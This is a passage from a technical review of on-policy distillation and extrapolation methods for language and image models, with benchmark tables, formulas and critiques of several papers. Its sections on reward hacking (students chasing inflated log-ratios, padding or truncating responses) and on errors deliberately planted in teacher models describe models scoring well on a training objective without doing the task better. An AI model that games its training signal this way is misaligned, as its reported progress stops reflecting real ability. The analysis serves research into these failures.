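If the student starts from the teacher's earlier checkpoint, this target is the same as ExOPD's with λ = 1/α. Otherwise, generally no value of α makes the target equal the teacher. Direct-OPD is therefore not designed to align the student with the teacher, and its KL penalty limits how far the student moves from its own starting point.

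In training, the student writes a response, and the teacher and its earlier checkpoint both score the student's most likely tokens at each position. Each token's reward is its log-ratio, weighted by the student's probability for that token. Scoring several tokens avoids the noise of scoring only the sampled one. As in ExOPD, a token gets no credit for the rewards of later tokens. Training responses stop at about 2,000 tokens.

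A suitable α is hard to choose in advance because the size of the log-ratios depends on how strongly RL changed the teacher. Feng and colleagues therefore adjust α during training. They raise it by 1% when the average weighted reward in a batch is positive, which holds the student closer to its starting point, and lower it by 1% when the average is negative. They keep α between 0.5 and 2.5.

They tested two teachers, each with its own earlier checkpoint:

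| Teacher | Student | AIME 2024, before and after | AIME 2025, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| JustRL-1.5B (51.3 and 37.5) | Qwen3-1.7B | 48.3 → 58.3 | 36.8 → 43.2 |
| JustRL-1.5B | R1-Distill-7B | 56.7 → 63.1 | 40.5 → 48.8 |
| JustRL-1.5B | Qwen3-4B | 72.5 → 77.6 | 65.6 → 68.8 |
| QuestA-Nemotron-1.5B (72.5 and 62.3) | Qwen3-1.7B | 48.3 → 59.0 | 36.8 → 43.1 |
| QuestA-Nemotron-1.5B | R1-Distill-7B | 56.3 → 61.2 | 39.5 → 44.0 |

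R1-Distill-7B and Qwen3-4B both started above their teacher, JustRL-1.5B, and still improved, but only part of the teacher's gain transferred to them. RL had raised JustRL-1.5B by 22.8 points on AIME 2024, and the students gained between 5.1 and 10.0. The other teacher was stronger than its students from the start, and they finished more than 11 points below it on AIME 2024. Those results show that the method works with a different RL recipe, but they provide little evidence about learning from a weaker model.

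Excluding the teacher's own RL, the transfer into Qwen3-1.7B took about four hours on eight A100 GPUs. Feng and colleagues emphasise the contrast with another group's direct RL on the same model, which took at least a week on 32. Their experiment with R1-Distill-7B allows a fairer comparison because they ran RL on the 1.5-billion-parameter teacher themselves. The full 1,500 steps took about 160 hours on 32 GPUs, compared with 320 hours for the 7-billion-parameter model. Students trained from the small model's checkpoints at step 600 or later scored higher on AIME 2025 than direct RL had after a similar time. Transfer therefore saves closer to half the training time for one student, and more if several students use the same teacher.

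Li and colleagues found that plain OPD succeeds when the student's and teacher's most likely tokens increasingly overlap. With Direct-OPD, this overlap rose for R1-Distill-7B, which shares its reasoning style with JustRL-1.5B. The overlap stayed lower for the Qwen3 students, but they still improved. So a student can benefit from a teacher's training without much overlap with the teacher, provided that the log-ratio ranks the student's own candidate tokens well.

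The ranking is less dependable late in a response. Feng and colleagues also trained Qwen3-1.7B on responses of 6,000 tokens, at a fixed α of 1. The model's preferences moved further in the direction of the teacher's RL than they did with 2,000 tokens, but its average over the two AIME tests was 45.6 instead of 48.8. The researchers suspect that the small models' log-ratios become large and unreliable deep into text that neither small model would have generated. A higher average reward also did not reliably go with higher accuracy.

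*Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation* (2026) points out that the shift is also limited to the improvements the weak teacher made. Its method uses the shift to rescale the student's own policy-gradient updates rather than using it as a target.

Fang and colleagues also tested Direct-OPD in the more usual setting, where the teacher is larger than the student. It beat plain OPD on all three teacher-student pairs, by 6.5, 4.0 and 5.6 points. In the last pair, the student's initial model was the only reference, so Direct-OPD and ExOPD had the same direction available, yet Direct-OPD scored 44.5 and ExOPD 33.8. The choice of reference can't explain this difference, so it must come from the strength of the extrapolation or other details of training.

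### Combining two directions

Fang and colleagues' own method, D²-OPD, uses both references when both are available. At each prefix it starts from two signals, the teacher's log-ratio against its own earlier checkpoint and its log-ratio against the student's start:

$$\Delta_T=\log\frac{\pi_T}{\pi_{T_0}},\qquad \Delta_S=\log\frac{\pi_T}{\pi_{S_0}}$$

It subtracts from each signal its average under the teacher's probabilities, so that the signal measures only preferences among tokens. The variances of the centred signals under the same probabilities, $\sigma_T^2$ and $\sigma_S^2$, then serve as squared distances from the teacher to the two references. The combined direction is

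$$d=(1-\eta)\,\Delta_T+\eta\,\Delta_S,\qquad \eta=\frac{\sigma_T^2}{\sigma_T^2+\sigma_S^2},$$

where $\Delta_T$ and $\Delta_S$ now stand for the centred signals. The nearer reference gets more weight. If the teacher's earlier checkpoint is close and the student's start is far away, $\sigma_T^2$ is the smaller variance, η is close to zero, and $\Delta_T$ dominates.

The formula comes from minimising the squared deviation of $d$ from each signal, with each deviation divided by that signal's variance. The idea is that an error of a given size turns a short vector more than a long one, so $d$ should stay closer to the short one.

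In the two-token example, the variances are 0.15 for the teacher's own shift and 0.38 for the student–teacher gap, so η is 0.28. The combined score is −0.16 for the first token and +0.07 for the second, so the target moves toward the second token, as post-training did. A simple average of the two signals would have followed the larger student–teacher gap and moved the target toward the first token. D²-OPD uses $d$ only for the direction and sets the distance from the teacher with a separate limit.

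Nothing in this rule measures whether a signal is useful. The teacher's earlier checkpoint may be close because post-training taught the teacher little at that prefix. The case for the weighting therefore rests on experiments, and Fang and colleagues ran one ablation (a test that removes one component at a time). An 8-billion-parameter teacher trained a 4-billion-parameter base model, and they averaged scores over AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC 2023, an easier competition:

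| Direction | Average score |
|---|---|
| Both signals combined | 47.19 |
| Student's start only | 45.12 |
| Teacher's earlier checkpoint only | 44.27 |
| No extrapolation | 34.22 |

Extrapolating in either direction gained about 10 points or more, and combining the two added another 2 to 3. That extra gain came entirely from the two AIME tests, since each direction alone scored higher than the combination on AMC 2023. Changing only the distance settings moved the combined method's score between 45.0 and 47.8, a range that includes the score of the version that used only the student's start. Combining the two directions plausibly helps, but one training run per version is not enough to establish that.

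The ablation also does not support reward correction. The teacher's earlier checkpoint should have been the cleaner reference, but it scored slightly below the student's starting checkpoint. The difference is too small to show that the student's checkpoint is better, because in another of Fang and colleagues' comparisons, ExOPD at λ = 1, which is mathematically plain OPD, scored 1.5 points below their actual OPD run. But if the student–teacher gap were mostly noise, as the argument for reward correction suggests, extrapolating along it should not have worked this well.

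### Image generators

Diffusion and flow-matching models make an image by starting from random noise and removing it over several steps. In the flow-matching models used here, the network predicts a velocity at each step, which is how much to change the image and in what direction. When the sampling is random, the next image comes from a Gaussian distribution whose mean depends on the velocity and whose variance depends only on the sampler.

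This makes the extrapolated target simple. Raising the teacher's Gaussian to the power λ and the reference model's to the power 1 − λ, then multiplying them, gives another Gaussian. The exponents sum to one, so the variance stays the same and only the mean moves. In terms of velocities, the target is

$$v_\lambda=v_T+(\lambda-1)(v_T-v_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

*GFD-OPD* and *DreOPD* both use this result. There is no equivalent of a very rare token that suddenly dominates the distribution. The KL divergence of the target from the teacher at each step grows with the square of λ − 1, so quadrupling λ − 1 multiplies the divergence by sixteen, compared with about eighty in the earlier three-token example. The student can also learn the target velocity directly by minimising the squared error.

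*GFD-OPD* distills the larger version of Stable Diffusion 3.5 into the Medium version, and extrapolates away from the student's starting point. Its purpose, which differs from Yang and colleagues', is to bring the student up to the teacher rather than past it. After distillation, the student's velocities had the teacher's direction but were too weak, and stayed too close to its original predictions. Aiming past the teacher makes up for that shortfall. Something similar could explain why the student's starting point works as a reference for language models, but Fang and colleagues' ablation cannot separate this explanation from others.

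*GFD-OPD* also shows how amplifying the difference between a small student's two predictions can amplify slight errors in them. Image generators commonly use classifier-free guidance, in which the model predicts one velocity with the text prompt and one without it, then extrapolates from the second through the first. When the small student learned to match a large teacher's guided output by combining its own two predictions, its KL divergence from the teacher was 0.068, compared with 0.041 for a student with a teacher of its own size. Training the small student to produce the guided output in a single prediction lowered the divergence to 0.050.

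### References made worse on purpose

Researchers sometimes call a model used only as something to move away from an "anti-expert". *DreOPD* makes one by slightly damaging the original image model, by rounding its weights or velocities to fewer bits or adding noise to the velocities. The reasoning is that a worse anti-expert is further from the teacher and so gives a stronger push.

The supporting theory treats every model as the original generator tilted toward a reward by some amount ρ. The original has ρ = 0, the teacher has ρ = 1, and a damaged reference has a negative ρ. The extrapolated target then has a tilt of

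$$\rho_{\mathrm{eff}}=1+(\lambda-1)(1-\rho).$$

At λ = 1.25, using the original model as the reference gives a tilt of 1.25, and using a damaged reference with ρ = −0.5 gives 1.375. Raising λ to 1.375 with the undamaged reference would give the same target. Damaging the reference can therefore produce a target that raising λ cannot only if it changes the direction of extrapolation, and the theory assumes that it does not. It is also unclear why rounding errors should point away from better images.

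Damaging the reference improved scores only slightly in a test with three specialist teachers. On GenEval, which checks whether an image contains the requested objects, the student scored 0.9668 with the undamaged reference and 0.9681 with the damaged one. The specialist teacher scored 0.9470, so nearly all the student's lead on GenEval came from ordinary extrapolation. For drawing legible text, the student scored 0.9281 with the undamaged reference and 0.9362 with the damaged one, compared with 0.9239 for the teacher.

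*DreOPD* compares six kinds of damage. Rounding velocities to 8 bits improved both the GenEval score and the text score, while rounding weights to 8 bits improved only the text score. The other four kinds lowered both. One of them, a very small amount of noise, should have had almost no effect, but it lowered the GenEval score by 0.008. This drop is as large as the biggest improvement from any kind of damage, so variation between training runs could account for much of the pattern.

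### A reference that moves with the student

*DexOPD* (Ke, Hu and colleagues, 2026) keeps the original image model as the reference for its teachers and adds a second direction from the student's own progress. It keeps a running average of the student's weights, which lags behind the student, and extends the change from that average to the current weights. It defines λ as the extra weight beyond the teacher, so its setting of 1.2 corresponds to 2.2 in ExOPD's notation.

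The student's recent direction may not be a good one, so reward models check it. For each prompt, the student generates four images from the same initial noise, one without extrapolation and three with increasing amounts. The reward models score the images, and training moves the student toward what distinguishes the higher-scoring ones. The check is necessary because, at the largest amount, extrapolated images lost about 60% of their comparisons on aesthetic quality.

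The choice of this second reference made a clear difference:

| Second reference | GenEval | Legible text | Aesthetic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lagging copy of the student | 0.9736 | 0.9515 | 6.49 |
| None | 0.9669 | 0.9408 | 6.44 |
| Original image model | 0.9633 | 0.9512 | 6.25 |

The GenEval and aesthetic scores were lower with the original model as the second reference than with no second reference. The aesthetic results warrant some caution because the same scoring model guided the training and graded the images.

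Ke and colleagues also extrapolated the text specialist by an extra weight of 0.8 without training a student. This raised its text score from 0.944 to 0.962 but lowered its GenEval score from 0.662 to 0.561. RL on legible text had changed other things in that teacher along the same direction, so extrapolation amplified those changes too.

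## What fails when extrapolation is too strong

When Ke and colleagues extrapolated their text specialist, its text became more legible but another skill got worse, because extrapolation amplified everything RL had changed. In language models, students trained with a high λ reportedly favour tokens with extreme log-ratios, write longer and longer responses, and solve fewer problems. A clear loss of accuracy has been reported at λ = 2. The explanations for these failures are mostly untested, and runaway length also occurs in plain OPD.

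### Chasing extreme log-ratios

Yang and colleagues attribute the decline they saw at λ = 1.5 to the risk of reward hacking, where a student raises its reward without doing the task better. In ExOPD the reward is the log-ratio, and some tokens may have a very large log-ratio for reasons unrelated to quality. A student that puts its probability on those tokens does well on the training objective but badly on the test. In the earlier three-token example, a token with 1% probability under the teacher had 46.5% in the target at λ = 2.

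A token's log-ratio is simple to compute, but the error that matters is the difference between it and the score the token deserves. Fang and colleagues prove that this error can do a great deal of harm even when it is small on average.

Their construction starts from a prefix where the teacher's distribution is already right, so every token deserves a score of zero and the target should equal the teacher. Now let one token, with probability ρ under the teacher, get a score that is too high by $c$. Its probability $m$ in the extrapolated target satisfies

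$$\frac{m}{1-m}=\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}\,e^{(\lambda-1)c}.$$

For any λ above 1, $c$ can be chosen to give the token any share of the target. The mean squared error of the scores, weighted by the teacher's probabilities, is $\rho(1-\rho)c^2$ once the scores are shifted to average zero. As the token gets rarer, the $c$ needed to keep its share fixed grows only logarithmically, so the mean squared error shrinks toward zero.

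When λ = 2, an error of 6.9 nats in the score of a token that the teacher uses 0.1% of the time raises that token's probability to 50% in the target distribution. Yet the root-mean-square error over tokens sampled from the teacher is only 0.22 nats. For a token that the teacher uses once in a million times, it takes an error of 13.8 nats to reach 50%, and the root-mean-square error falls to 0.014 nats. The scores would therefore look almost perfect if checked on text sampled from the teacher, because that text hardly ever contains the token.

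The proof covers every λ above 1, but the error it needs depends heavily on λ. For a token with a probability of 0.1% under the teacher, this is how many times too high the ratio of teacher to reference probability has to be:

| Token's probability in the target | λ = 1.25 | λ = 1.5 | λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 100 | 10 |
| 50% | 1,000,000,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000 |

At λ = 1.25, a single rare token can take over the target only if its ratio is extremely wrong. At λ = 2, a thousandfold error is enough, and a reference model can produce one by giving the token a probability of one in a million. Smaller increases in a bad token's probability also matter, because a reasoning response has thousands of positions where one can appear. This arithmetic is consistent with a method working at 1.25 and failing at 2, but it does not show that such tokens occur in practice.

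The construction also describes the target, which a student may never reach. ExOPD scores only the tokens that the student samples, so a token that the student almost never writes almost never receives its inflated score. Fang and colleagues point out that the reverse-KL gradient for a token vanishes as the student's probability for it goes to zero. An overrated token's probability would therefore rise slowly at first, then faster as the student samples it more often. It is unclear whether it would rise much in a run of 50 steps.

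Direct evidence of log-ratio hacking would be a record of which tokens gain probability at a high λ, together with their log-ratios and their effect on the answer. Yang and colleagues do not report one, and neither do Sun and colleagues, who give the same explanation as a motivation for their own method. Yang and colleagues found that at λ = 1.25 the student's next-token probabilities were more spread out than under plain OPD. This could mean that rare tokens were gaining probability, but Yang and colleagues attribute it to the longer responses. Log-ratio hacking is possible in theory and a reasonable guess about what happened at λ = 1.5, but these experiments do not show that it occurred.

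### Why responses get longer

Yang and colleagues found in their sweeps that responses grew longer as λ rose from 0 to 1, and kept growing above 1. They tentatively suggest that the implicit reward has a length bias. A response's reward is the sum of its tokens' log-ratios, so if those log-ratios are typically positive, a longer response gets a higher reward regardless of its quality.

This explanation is incomplete for ExOPD, because the update credits each token only with its own log-ratio and not with those of later tokens. The bias would therefore have to show up at individual tokens, most obviously at the one that ends the response.

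Extrapolation could lengthen responses even if the scores contained no errors. RL had already made the teachers' responses longer than the original model's. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the reference model stops after 2% of its sentences and the teacher after 1%, so that their responses average 50 and 100 sentences. Stopping then has a negative log-ratio, so extrapolation makes it rarer still. The target's responses average about 119 sentences at λ = 1.25, 142 at 1.5 and 201 at 2. In this account, the extra length continues the change that RL made to the teacher, and it may or may not improve the student's answers.

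Fang and colleagues propose a different mechanism that follows from their construction. Some tokens that the teacher rarely uses prolong or repeat the reasoning, for instance by reopening a finished solution. If the log-ratio is too high for these tokens, a fixed λ can give them substantial probability. They suggest this only as a possible contributing cause and do not test it.

Their experiments do confirm the symptom, as ExOPD's students generally wrote much longer responses than those trained with most other methods. In two of the three teacher–student pairs, responses from several methods came close to the 31,744-token limit. Direct-OPD also extrapolates, but its responses were among the shorter ones. EOPD produced long responses as well, though it does not extrapolate and instead adds a forward-KL loss where the teacher is uncertain.

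Two groups have now seen ExOPD lengthen responses, but the reason is still conjecture. In the pair where ExOPD and Direct-OPD used the same log-ratio, a bias in that log-ratio cannot fully explain the difference in length. Length bias and overrated rare tokens both remain possible explanations, since stronger extrapolation would make either one worse.

Longer responses use more compute and can also lower measured accuracy. A response that reaches the token limit before stating a final answer counts as wrong, so some of the accuracy lost at high λ may be due to length. Yang and colleagues cut off evaluation responses at 16,384 tokens, about half of Fang and colleagues' limit.

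### Length failures in plain distillation

In plain OPD (λ = 1), the reference model cancels out of the objective, so a bias in the log-ratio cannot affect training. But plain OPD can also produce runaway response lengths.

Wang and colleagues describe two forms of what they call length exploitation. When they distilled a 4-billion-parameter teacher with extra RL into Qwen3-1.7B, responses grew sharply and accuracy fell, while the student's average score under the teacher's probabilities kept rising. With a 1.7-billion-parameter teacher and a base model as the student, responses shrank. Late in training, the student wrote a safe opening and stopped, and it still scored well because the teacher would have opened in much the same way.

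They trace both forms to averaging over tokens. Suppose the reasoning in a wrong response runs to $n$ tokens with a negative average score $u$, and the student pads it with $k$ more tokens that average $w$. The average for the whole response is then

$$\frac{nu+kw}{n+k},$$

which moves from $u$ toward $w$ as the padding grows. If 1,000 tokens of wrong reasoning average −0.5 and the student adds 9,000 tokens that score zero, the average for the response improves to −0.05. Stopping early works the other way round, since it keeps the well-scored opening and leaves out the riskier reasoning.

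The formula shows why a rising average score is not evidence of progress. Its explanation of why the student pads its responses is less convincing. Each filler token receives only its own score in the update, so a score of zero does not train the student to write more filler. However, if the software divides the loss by the length of the response, padding can weaken the correction of the wrong reasoning.

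Wang and colleagues tried two ways of taming extreme token scores. One clips every score to a fixed range. The other replaces a score $s$ by $\operatorname{sign}(s)\ln(1+|s|)$, which turns −10 into about −2.4 and leaves small scores almost unchanged. With Qwen3-1.7B-Base as the student, the averages over seven mathematics benchmarks were:

| Teacher | Plain OPD | Clipped scores | Compressed scores |
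|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion parameters, after RL | 28.1 | 28.6 | 30.4 |
| 4 billion parameters, after RL | 26.7 | 28.1 | 26.8 |

With the larger teacher, clipping also gave shorter responses than plain OPD. This is some evidence that extreme token scores do harm even at λ = 1, although the scores here compare the teacher with the student rather than with the reference model. The numbers may be unreliable, because the paper's results for the larger teacher conflict. The student trained with that teacher scores near 2% on AIME 2025 in the text, as reported earlier, but 9.4% with plain OPD and 13.5% with clipping in the table.

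A fuller picture of a collapse comes from Cui, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation*. They reproduced a pairing that Li and colleagues had found to fail, in which Qwen3-4B teaches Qwen3-1.7B-Base, with training responses limited to 8,192 tokens. On the AIME tests of 2024 to 2026 they measured:

| Model | Accuracy | Average length (tokens) | Responses that hit the limit | Severely repetitive responses |
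|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 19.6% | 3,090 | 2.1% | 0% |
| Student before OPD | 0.2% | 1,180 | 4.1% | 4.2% |
| Student after OPD | 5.4% | 8,160 | 99.4% | 38.0% |

Accuracy rose slightly from near zero, but nearly every response reached the length limit, and more than a third were severely repetitive. These problems were not visible in the training loss, which settled as smoothly as in a successful run with JustRL-1.5B as the teacher.

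The cause was visible before training began. Cui and colleagues sampled responses from the untrained student and ranked them by their average score under the teacher's probabilities. With JustRL-1.5B as the teacher, the highest-ranked responses were more often correct and tended to be shorter. With Qwen3-4B, they were almost never correct, and were longer and more repetitive than the rest. Training then made such responses common, although the teacher rarely writes similar ones. Teachers with 8 and 30 billion parameters showed a similar pattern.

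A likely reason is that repetition is easy to predict. Once a phrase has appeared several times in a row, a language model gives it a high probability of appearing again, even if the model would never have started the loop. If so, extrapolation may add little inside a loop, because the teacher and the reference model would both give the next repeated token a high probability, so the log-ratio would be close to zero. It could still matter at the tokens that start or end the loop.

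Cui and colleagues tested their diagnosis by excluding from the loss every response that hit the length limit, while keeping the same teacher. The student recovered from the collapse, and its average over AMC 2023 and the three AIME tests rose from 10.2 to 13.2, although only about 10% of the sampled responses still counted toward the loss. The gains were 0.5 points with the 8-billion-parameter teacher and 2.6 with the 30-billion-parameter one. Fine-tuning the student before OPD avoided the collapse and gave an average of 16.4, though that student also started out better.

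These interventions make the collapse at λ = 1 the best-explained failure in this group, at least for small models and mathematics. ExOPD keeps the whole OPD score and adds to it, so it can inherit the same problem. Neither study varied λ, so they don't show how much worse extrapolation would make it. A long response from an ExOPD student could therefore have the same cause, and showing that λ was too high requires a comparison run at λ = 1 with the same models, data and length limit.

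### Where accuracy peaks

Sweeps over λ give the most direct evidence that stronger extrapolation can hurt performance. In the Qwen3-4B rows below, the teacher and student are the same size. In the last row, the teacher has 8 billion parameters and the student is a 4-billion-parameter base model. Code averages are calculated differently for the two groups, so scores are comparable only within a row.

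| Experiment | λ = 1 | λ = 1.25 | Larger values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues, mathematics | 46.5 | 48.0 | Lower at 1.5 |
| Yang and colleagues, code | 60.8 | 62.1 | Lower at 1.5 |
| Sun and colleagues, mathematics | 46.28 | 47.47 | None higher |
| Sun and colleagues, code | 62.55 | 61.72 | 63.60 at 1.5, the best |
| Sun and colleagues, two teachers, mathematics | 46.43 | 46.98 | 46.98 at 1.75, a tie for best |
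| Sun and colleagues, two teachers, code | 61.99 | 62.90 | None higher |
| Fang and colleagues, mathematics | 26.08 | 32.08 | 23.33 at 2 |

The clearest decline is in Fang and colleagues' experiment. Raising λ from 1.25 to 2 lowered the student's score by almost 9 points, to below its score at λ = 1. Each setting had a single training run, but the drop is much larger than the 1.5-point difference between their two equivalent runs at λ = 1. The drop came from AIME 2025 and AMC 2023, while the AIME 2024 score barely changed.

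The evidence is much weaker between 1.25 and 1.75. Yang and colleagues show their results at 1.5 only in charts, and say that a λ that high "may lead to instability". Sun and colleagues found that code accuracy peaked at 1.5. In their two-teacher mathematics runs, 1.25 and 1.75 gave the same number of correct responses, 1,804 out of 3,840. That tie would be surprising if tokens with extreme log-ratios had dominated the student's training by 1.75.

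Differences this small are also hard to interpret because the test responses are sampled. In the single-teacher code experiment, ExOPD at λ = 1.25 produced 24 fewer correct responses than plain OPD, out of 2,868. Sampling alone can move a score by several tenths of a point, and differences between training runs add more variation. Sun and colleagues refer to repeated experiments but do not report how much the results varied between them. The code score's fall at λ = 1.25 and rise at λ = 1.5 looks more like noise than a real dip followed by a peak.

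### What the rerun confirms

Sun and colleagues' rerun is close to a direct replication and even uses the same number of training steps. Their teachers' scores match those of Yang and colleagues' teachers on all four mathematics tests to within rounding, so the teachers are probably the same. The rerun therefore tests whether ExOPD's training gives the same result twice, but it gives little evidence about other teachers.

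The gains from extrapolation are most consistent in mathematics with a single teacher. ExOPD at λ = 1.25 beat plain OPD on all four tests, by 0.6 to 1.8 points, and its average was 1.5 points above the teacher's. With two teachers, the advantage in mathematics came almost entirely from AIME 2024, where ExOPD led by 4.1 points, and it was 2.1 points behind on the November round of HMMT.

The code results are less favourable. With a single teacher, nearly all of ExOPD's deficit came from MBPP+, a set of short programming tasks, where it scored 67.5 and plain OPD scored 69.3. In the original experiment, ExOPD led by 0.8 points on the same benchmark.

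In the rerun, the student also failed to surpass its teacher on code at λ = 1.25, the value from the original paper. The code teacher scored 63.49, while ExOPD scored 61.72 with one teacher and 62.90 with two. Only the single-teacher run at λ = 1.5 beat the teacher, by 0.11 points.

The best λ should vary with the task, because the formula multiplies λ by the log-ratio, whose size depends on how much RL changed the teacher. Yang and colleagues trained their mathematics teacher for 500 steps and their code teacher for 300. If RL changed the code teacher less, it would take a higher λ to move the target equally far past that teacher. This would fit the peak that Sun and colleagues found at 1.5, but not the decline on code that Yang and colleagues found at the same value.

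Training length also matters. Yang and colleagues found that distilling for more steps than they settled on could make the student generalise worse, which they attributed to overfitting. With λ above 1, extra steps also give the student more time to move past the teacher toward the target. A λ that works for 50 steps may therefore be too high for a longer run, and testing each value takes another full round of training and evaluation.

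## Teacher errors under imitation and under extrapolation

Keeping the student close to its teacher is one way to avoid the failures of a high λ. But a teacher only approximates what its developers want, and a student that copies it well also copies its errors. Extrapolating past the teacher does not reliably remove those errors and can make some of them much more common.

### Teacher hacking

*On Teacher Hacking in Language Model Distillation* (Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues, 2025) studies a failure called teacher hacking. Let $\pi_k$ be the student after $k$ training steps and ρ the correct distribution of responses, which the teacher only approximates. Teacher hacking occurs when the distance from $\pi_k$ to the teacher falls during training while the distance from $\pi_k$ to ρ rises.

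A student that starts out better than its teacher is bound to get worse as it learns to match the teacher, much as JustRL-1.5B lost its gains when it learned from its own earlier checkpoint. The more interesting case is a student that starts out worse than its teacher. Teacher hacking also differs from overfitting, in which the student matches the teacher on the training prompts but not on new ones. In teacher hacking, the match improves on new prompts too.

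Normally nobody can measure the distance to ρ, because nobody knows the correct probabilities. Tiapkin and colleagues therefore treated the probabilities of a third model, the oracle, as correct. The oracle, Flan-T5-XL, has 3 billion parameters. It wrote responses to between 25,000 and 100,000 prompts for each of three tasks: summarising news, translating English into German and following instructions. The teacher and student were smaller T5 models, with 77 to 800 million parameters, and both first trained on the oracle's responses. The student then trained on the teacher's probabilities alone, using 200,000 to 500,000 prompts.

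In the main experiment, a 250-million-parameter student learned to summarise news from 50 passes over a fixed set of responses written by an 800-million-parameter teacher. The student kept getting closer to the teacher on held-out prompts, but its distance from the oracle fell at first and then rose. Changing the loss from forward KL to reverse KL did not prevent the rise, but generating fresh responses for every batch did, whether the teacher or the student wrote them.

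Developers could also watch for a warning sign that requires no oracle, because it involves only the student's distance to the teacher. With fresh responses, this distance followed a polynomial convergence law, $d_k\approx Ck^{-a}$, which is a straight line on log-log axes. With the fixed dataset, the curve departed from that line when teacher hacking appeared. But the sign is not specific to teacher hacking. When the 800-million-parameter teacher trained a 77-million-parameter student on a fixed dataset, the distance to the teacher itself rose slightly, which Tiapkin and colleagues attribute to ordinary overfitting.

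The simplest remedy is to stop after one to three passes over the data. Mixing in fresh responses also works. When the student wrote new responses for 10% of the batches, its distance from the oracle levelled off instead of rising, and at 50% the hacking disappeared. If the dataset must stay fixed, more varied prompts help. Spreading the same number of responses over fewer prompts made the hacking worse, although the training loss and the distance to the teacher hardly changed. Prompt variety made almost no difference in translation, possibly because the sentences were short and similar. Generating two or three responses per prompt helped in all three tasks.

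These results are reassuring for OPD, which normally uses fresh responses, although the models were small and of an older design. Even with fresh responses, the student is still trained to match the teacher, including its errors. The student can also pick up a particular error while its average distance to the oracle falls, so finding out which errors transfer requires tracking them individually.

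### Why rare errors should transfer slowly

Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *ErrOPD*, did this by planting known errors in teachers. They expected the result to depend on how often the student already made the error. In OPD with reverse KL, the average change in a token's logit at a given prefix is

$$\Delta z_v\;\propto\;\pi_\theta(v)\,\big(A(v)-\bar A\big),$$

where $A(v)$ is the token's score and $\bar A$ is the average score over the student's choices. The factor $\pi_\theta(v)$ reflects the earlier point that a token the student almost never writes almost never receives its score. Scoring the full vocabulary removes the sampling noise but leaves the factor in place, because it computes the same average exactly.

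Suppose the student has to choose between an error and a correct token. The student makes the error with probability $p$ and the teacher with probability $q$. With learning rate η and $\operatorname{logit}p=\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, the log-odds of the error change at these rates:

$$\text{reverse KL: } 2\eta\,p(1-p)(\operatorname{logit}q-\operatorname{logit}p),\qquad \text{forward KL: } 2\eta\,(q-p)$$

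Forward KL here also uses responses written by the student, but at each position the student learns from a token sampled from the teacher, so it can learn an error that it never makes itself. If the teacher errs 20% of the time and the student 0.07%, the rate is 0.008η under reverse KL and 0.40η under forward KL, about fifty times larger. If the student already errs 10% of the time, the rates are 0.15η and 0.20η. Both rates are zero when $p=q$, so in this simplified model the two objectives lead to the same error rate, but reverse KL starts much more slowly.

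### Planted errors

In the main task, a model scores eight items and returns the scores as a list in JSON, a structured text format. Li, Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned teachers on lists that ended one item early a fifth of the time. The teachers then made this error in 19–22% of their samples, while the students made it in at most one of 808. Each student trained for 42 steps of 128 prompts, with everything but the objective held fixed. The table gives the average rise in the student's error rate over five runs:

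| Student and teacher (parameters) | Teacher's error rate | Rise with reverse KL (points) | Rise with forward KL (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion from 4 billion | 19.4% | under 0.05 | 13.4 |
| Llama 3, 3 billion from 8 billion | 21.8% | 0 | 19.6 |
| Qwen3.5, 0.8 billion from 9 billion | 22.0% | under 0.05 | 19.7 |
| Qwen3.5, 2 billion from 9 billion | 22.0% | 0 | 16.4 |
| Qwen3.5, 4 billion from 9 billion | 22.0% | −0.1 | 14.8 |
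| Olmo 3, 7 billion from 32 billion | 20.8% | 0 | 23.4 |

They saw the same split with a repeated item ID, extra text after a database query, and a wrong number inside a query. With a made-up ID ten tokens long, forward KL taught the student to depart from the real IDs but not to write the teacher's string, while reverse KL taught it neither.

The best evidence for the explanation is an intervention by Li, Jiang and colleagues. They rescaled the reverse-KL gradient to the size of the forward-KL gradient, only at the point where the list either ends or continues, and left its direction unchanged. The Qwen3 student then made the error in 20% of samples and the Llama student in 24%. So the size of the gradient at this one rare point accounts for the difference. Even a modest increase can cause the error, since tripling the gradient there brought the Qwen3 student's error rate to 7%.

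The formula predicts speed less well. It implies a rise of 1.7 points for the Qwen3 student under reverse KL, but none occurred. It also implies that the log-odds change faster at prefixes where the student's error probability is higher, but Li, Jiang and colleagues did not find this. All prefixes share the model's weights, so updates at other prefixes can outweigh the small push at the error itself.

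### Delay rather than protection

With longer training, reverse KL can transfer the error too. Over 210 steps, three of eight Qwen3 runs reached roughly the teacher's error rate, while the other five made the error in at most one of 800 samples. On the same task, two of eight Olmo runs and one of 24 Llama runs learned the error.

The delay disappears if the student already makes the error, even very rarely. Qwen3 students that started with an error rate of 0.11% or more reached at least half the teacher's rate within 42 steps, while those starting at 0.05% did not. For Qwen3.5-4B, the threshold was between 0.09% and 0.33%.

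A student can also pick up a teacher's error while learning a correction from it. One Qwen3 student never ended its lists early but often ran past the eighth item, where its teacher correctly stopped. Learning to stop there also made it stop one item too soon in 9% of samples. A teacher without the planted error of stopping early corrected the overrun just as well, and its student almost never stopped early.

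It is unclear how far the delay extends to habits that nobody planted. In a mathematics run, Li, Jiang and colleagues looked at phrases typical of the teacher but absent from 1,024 of the student's initial samples. After 30 steps of plain OPD, the student had closed at least 97% of the gap to the teacher's frequency for half of these phrases. This run had about 57 times the training budget of the planted-error runs, counting learning rate, prompts and steps together. The phrases also mostly combined words the student already used, so they may have been easier to learn than the planted errors.

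Ordinary evaluation can miss inherited errors. Greedy decoding always takes the most likely token, so it will not show an error that the student makes a fifth of the time if the correct token is still more likely. Under forward KL, 99.7% of the Qwen3 student's greedy outputs were valid, although it ended the list early in more than a tenth of its random samples.

### What λ above 1 does to an error

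In these experiments the reference model was the student's starting checkpoint. The ExOPD score of a token can then be rearranged as

$$\lambda(\log\pi_T-\log\pi_\theta)+(\lambda-1)(\log\pi_\theta-\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

The second bracket is positive for any token that the student has become more likely to write since training began, so it reinforces whatever has already transferred, including errors.

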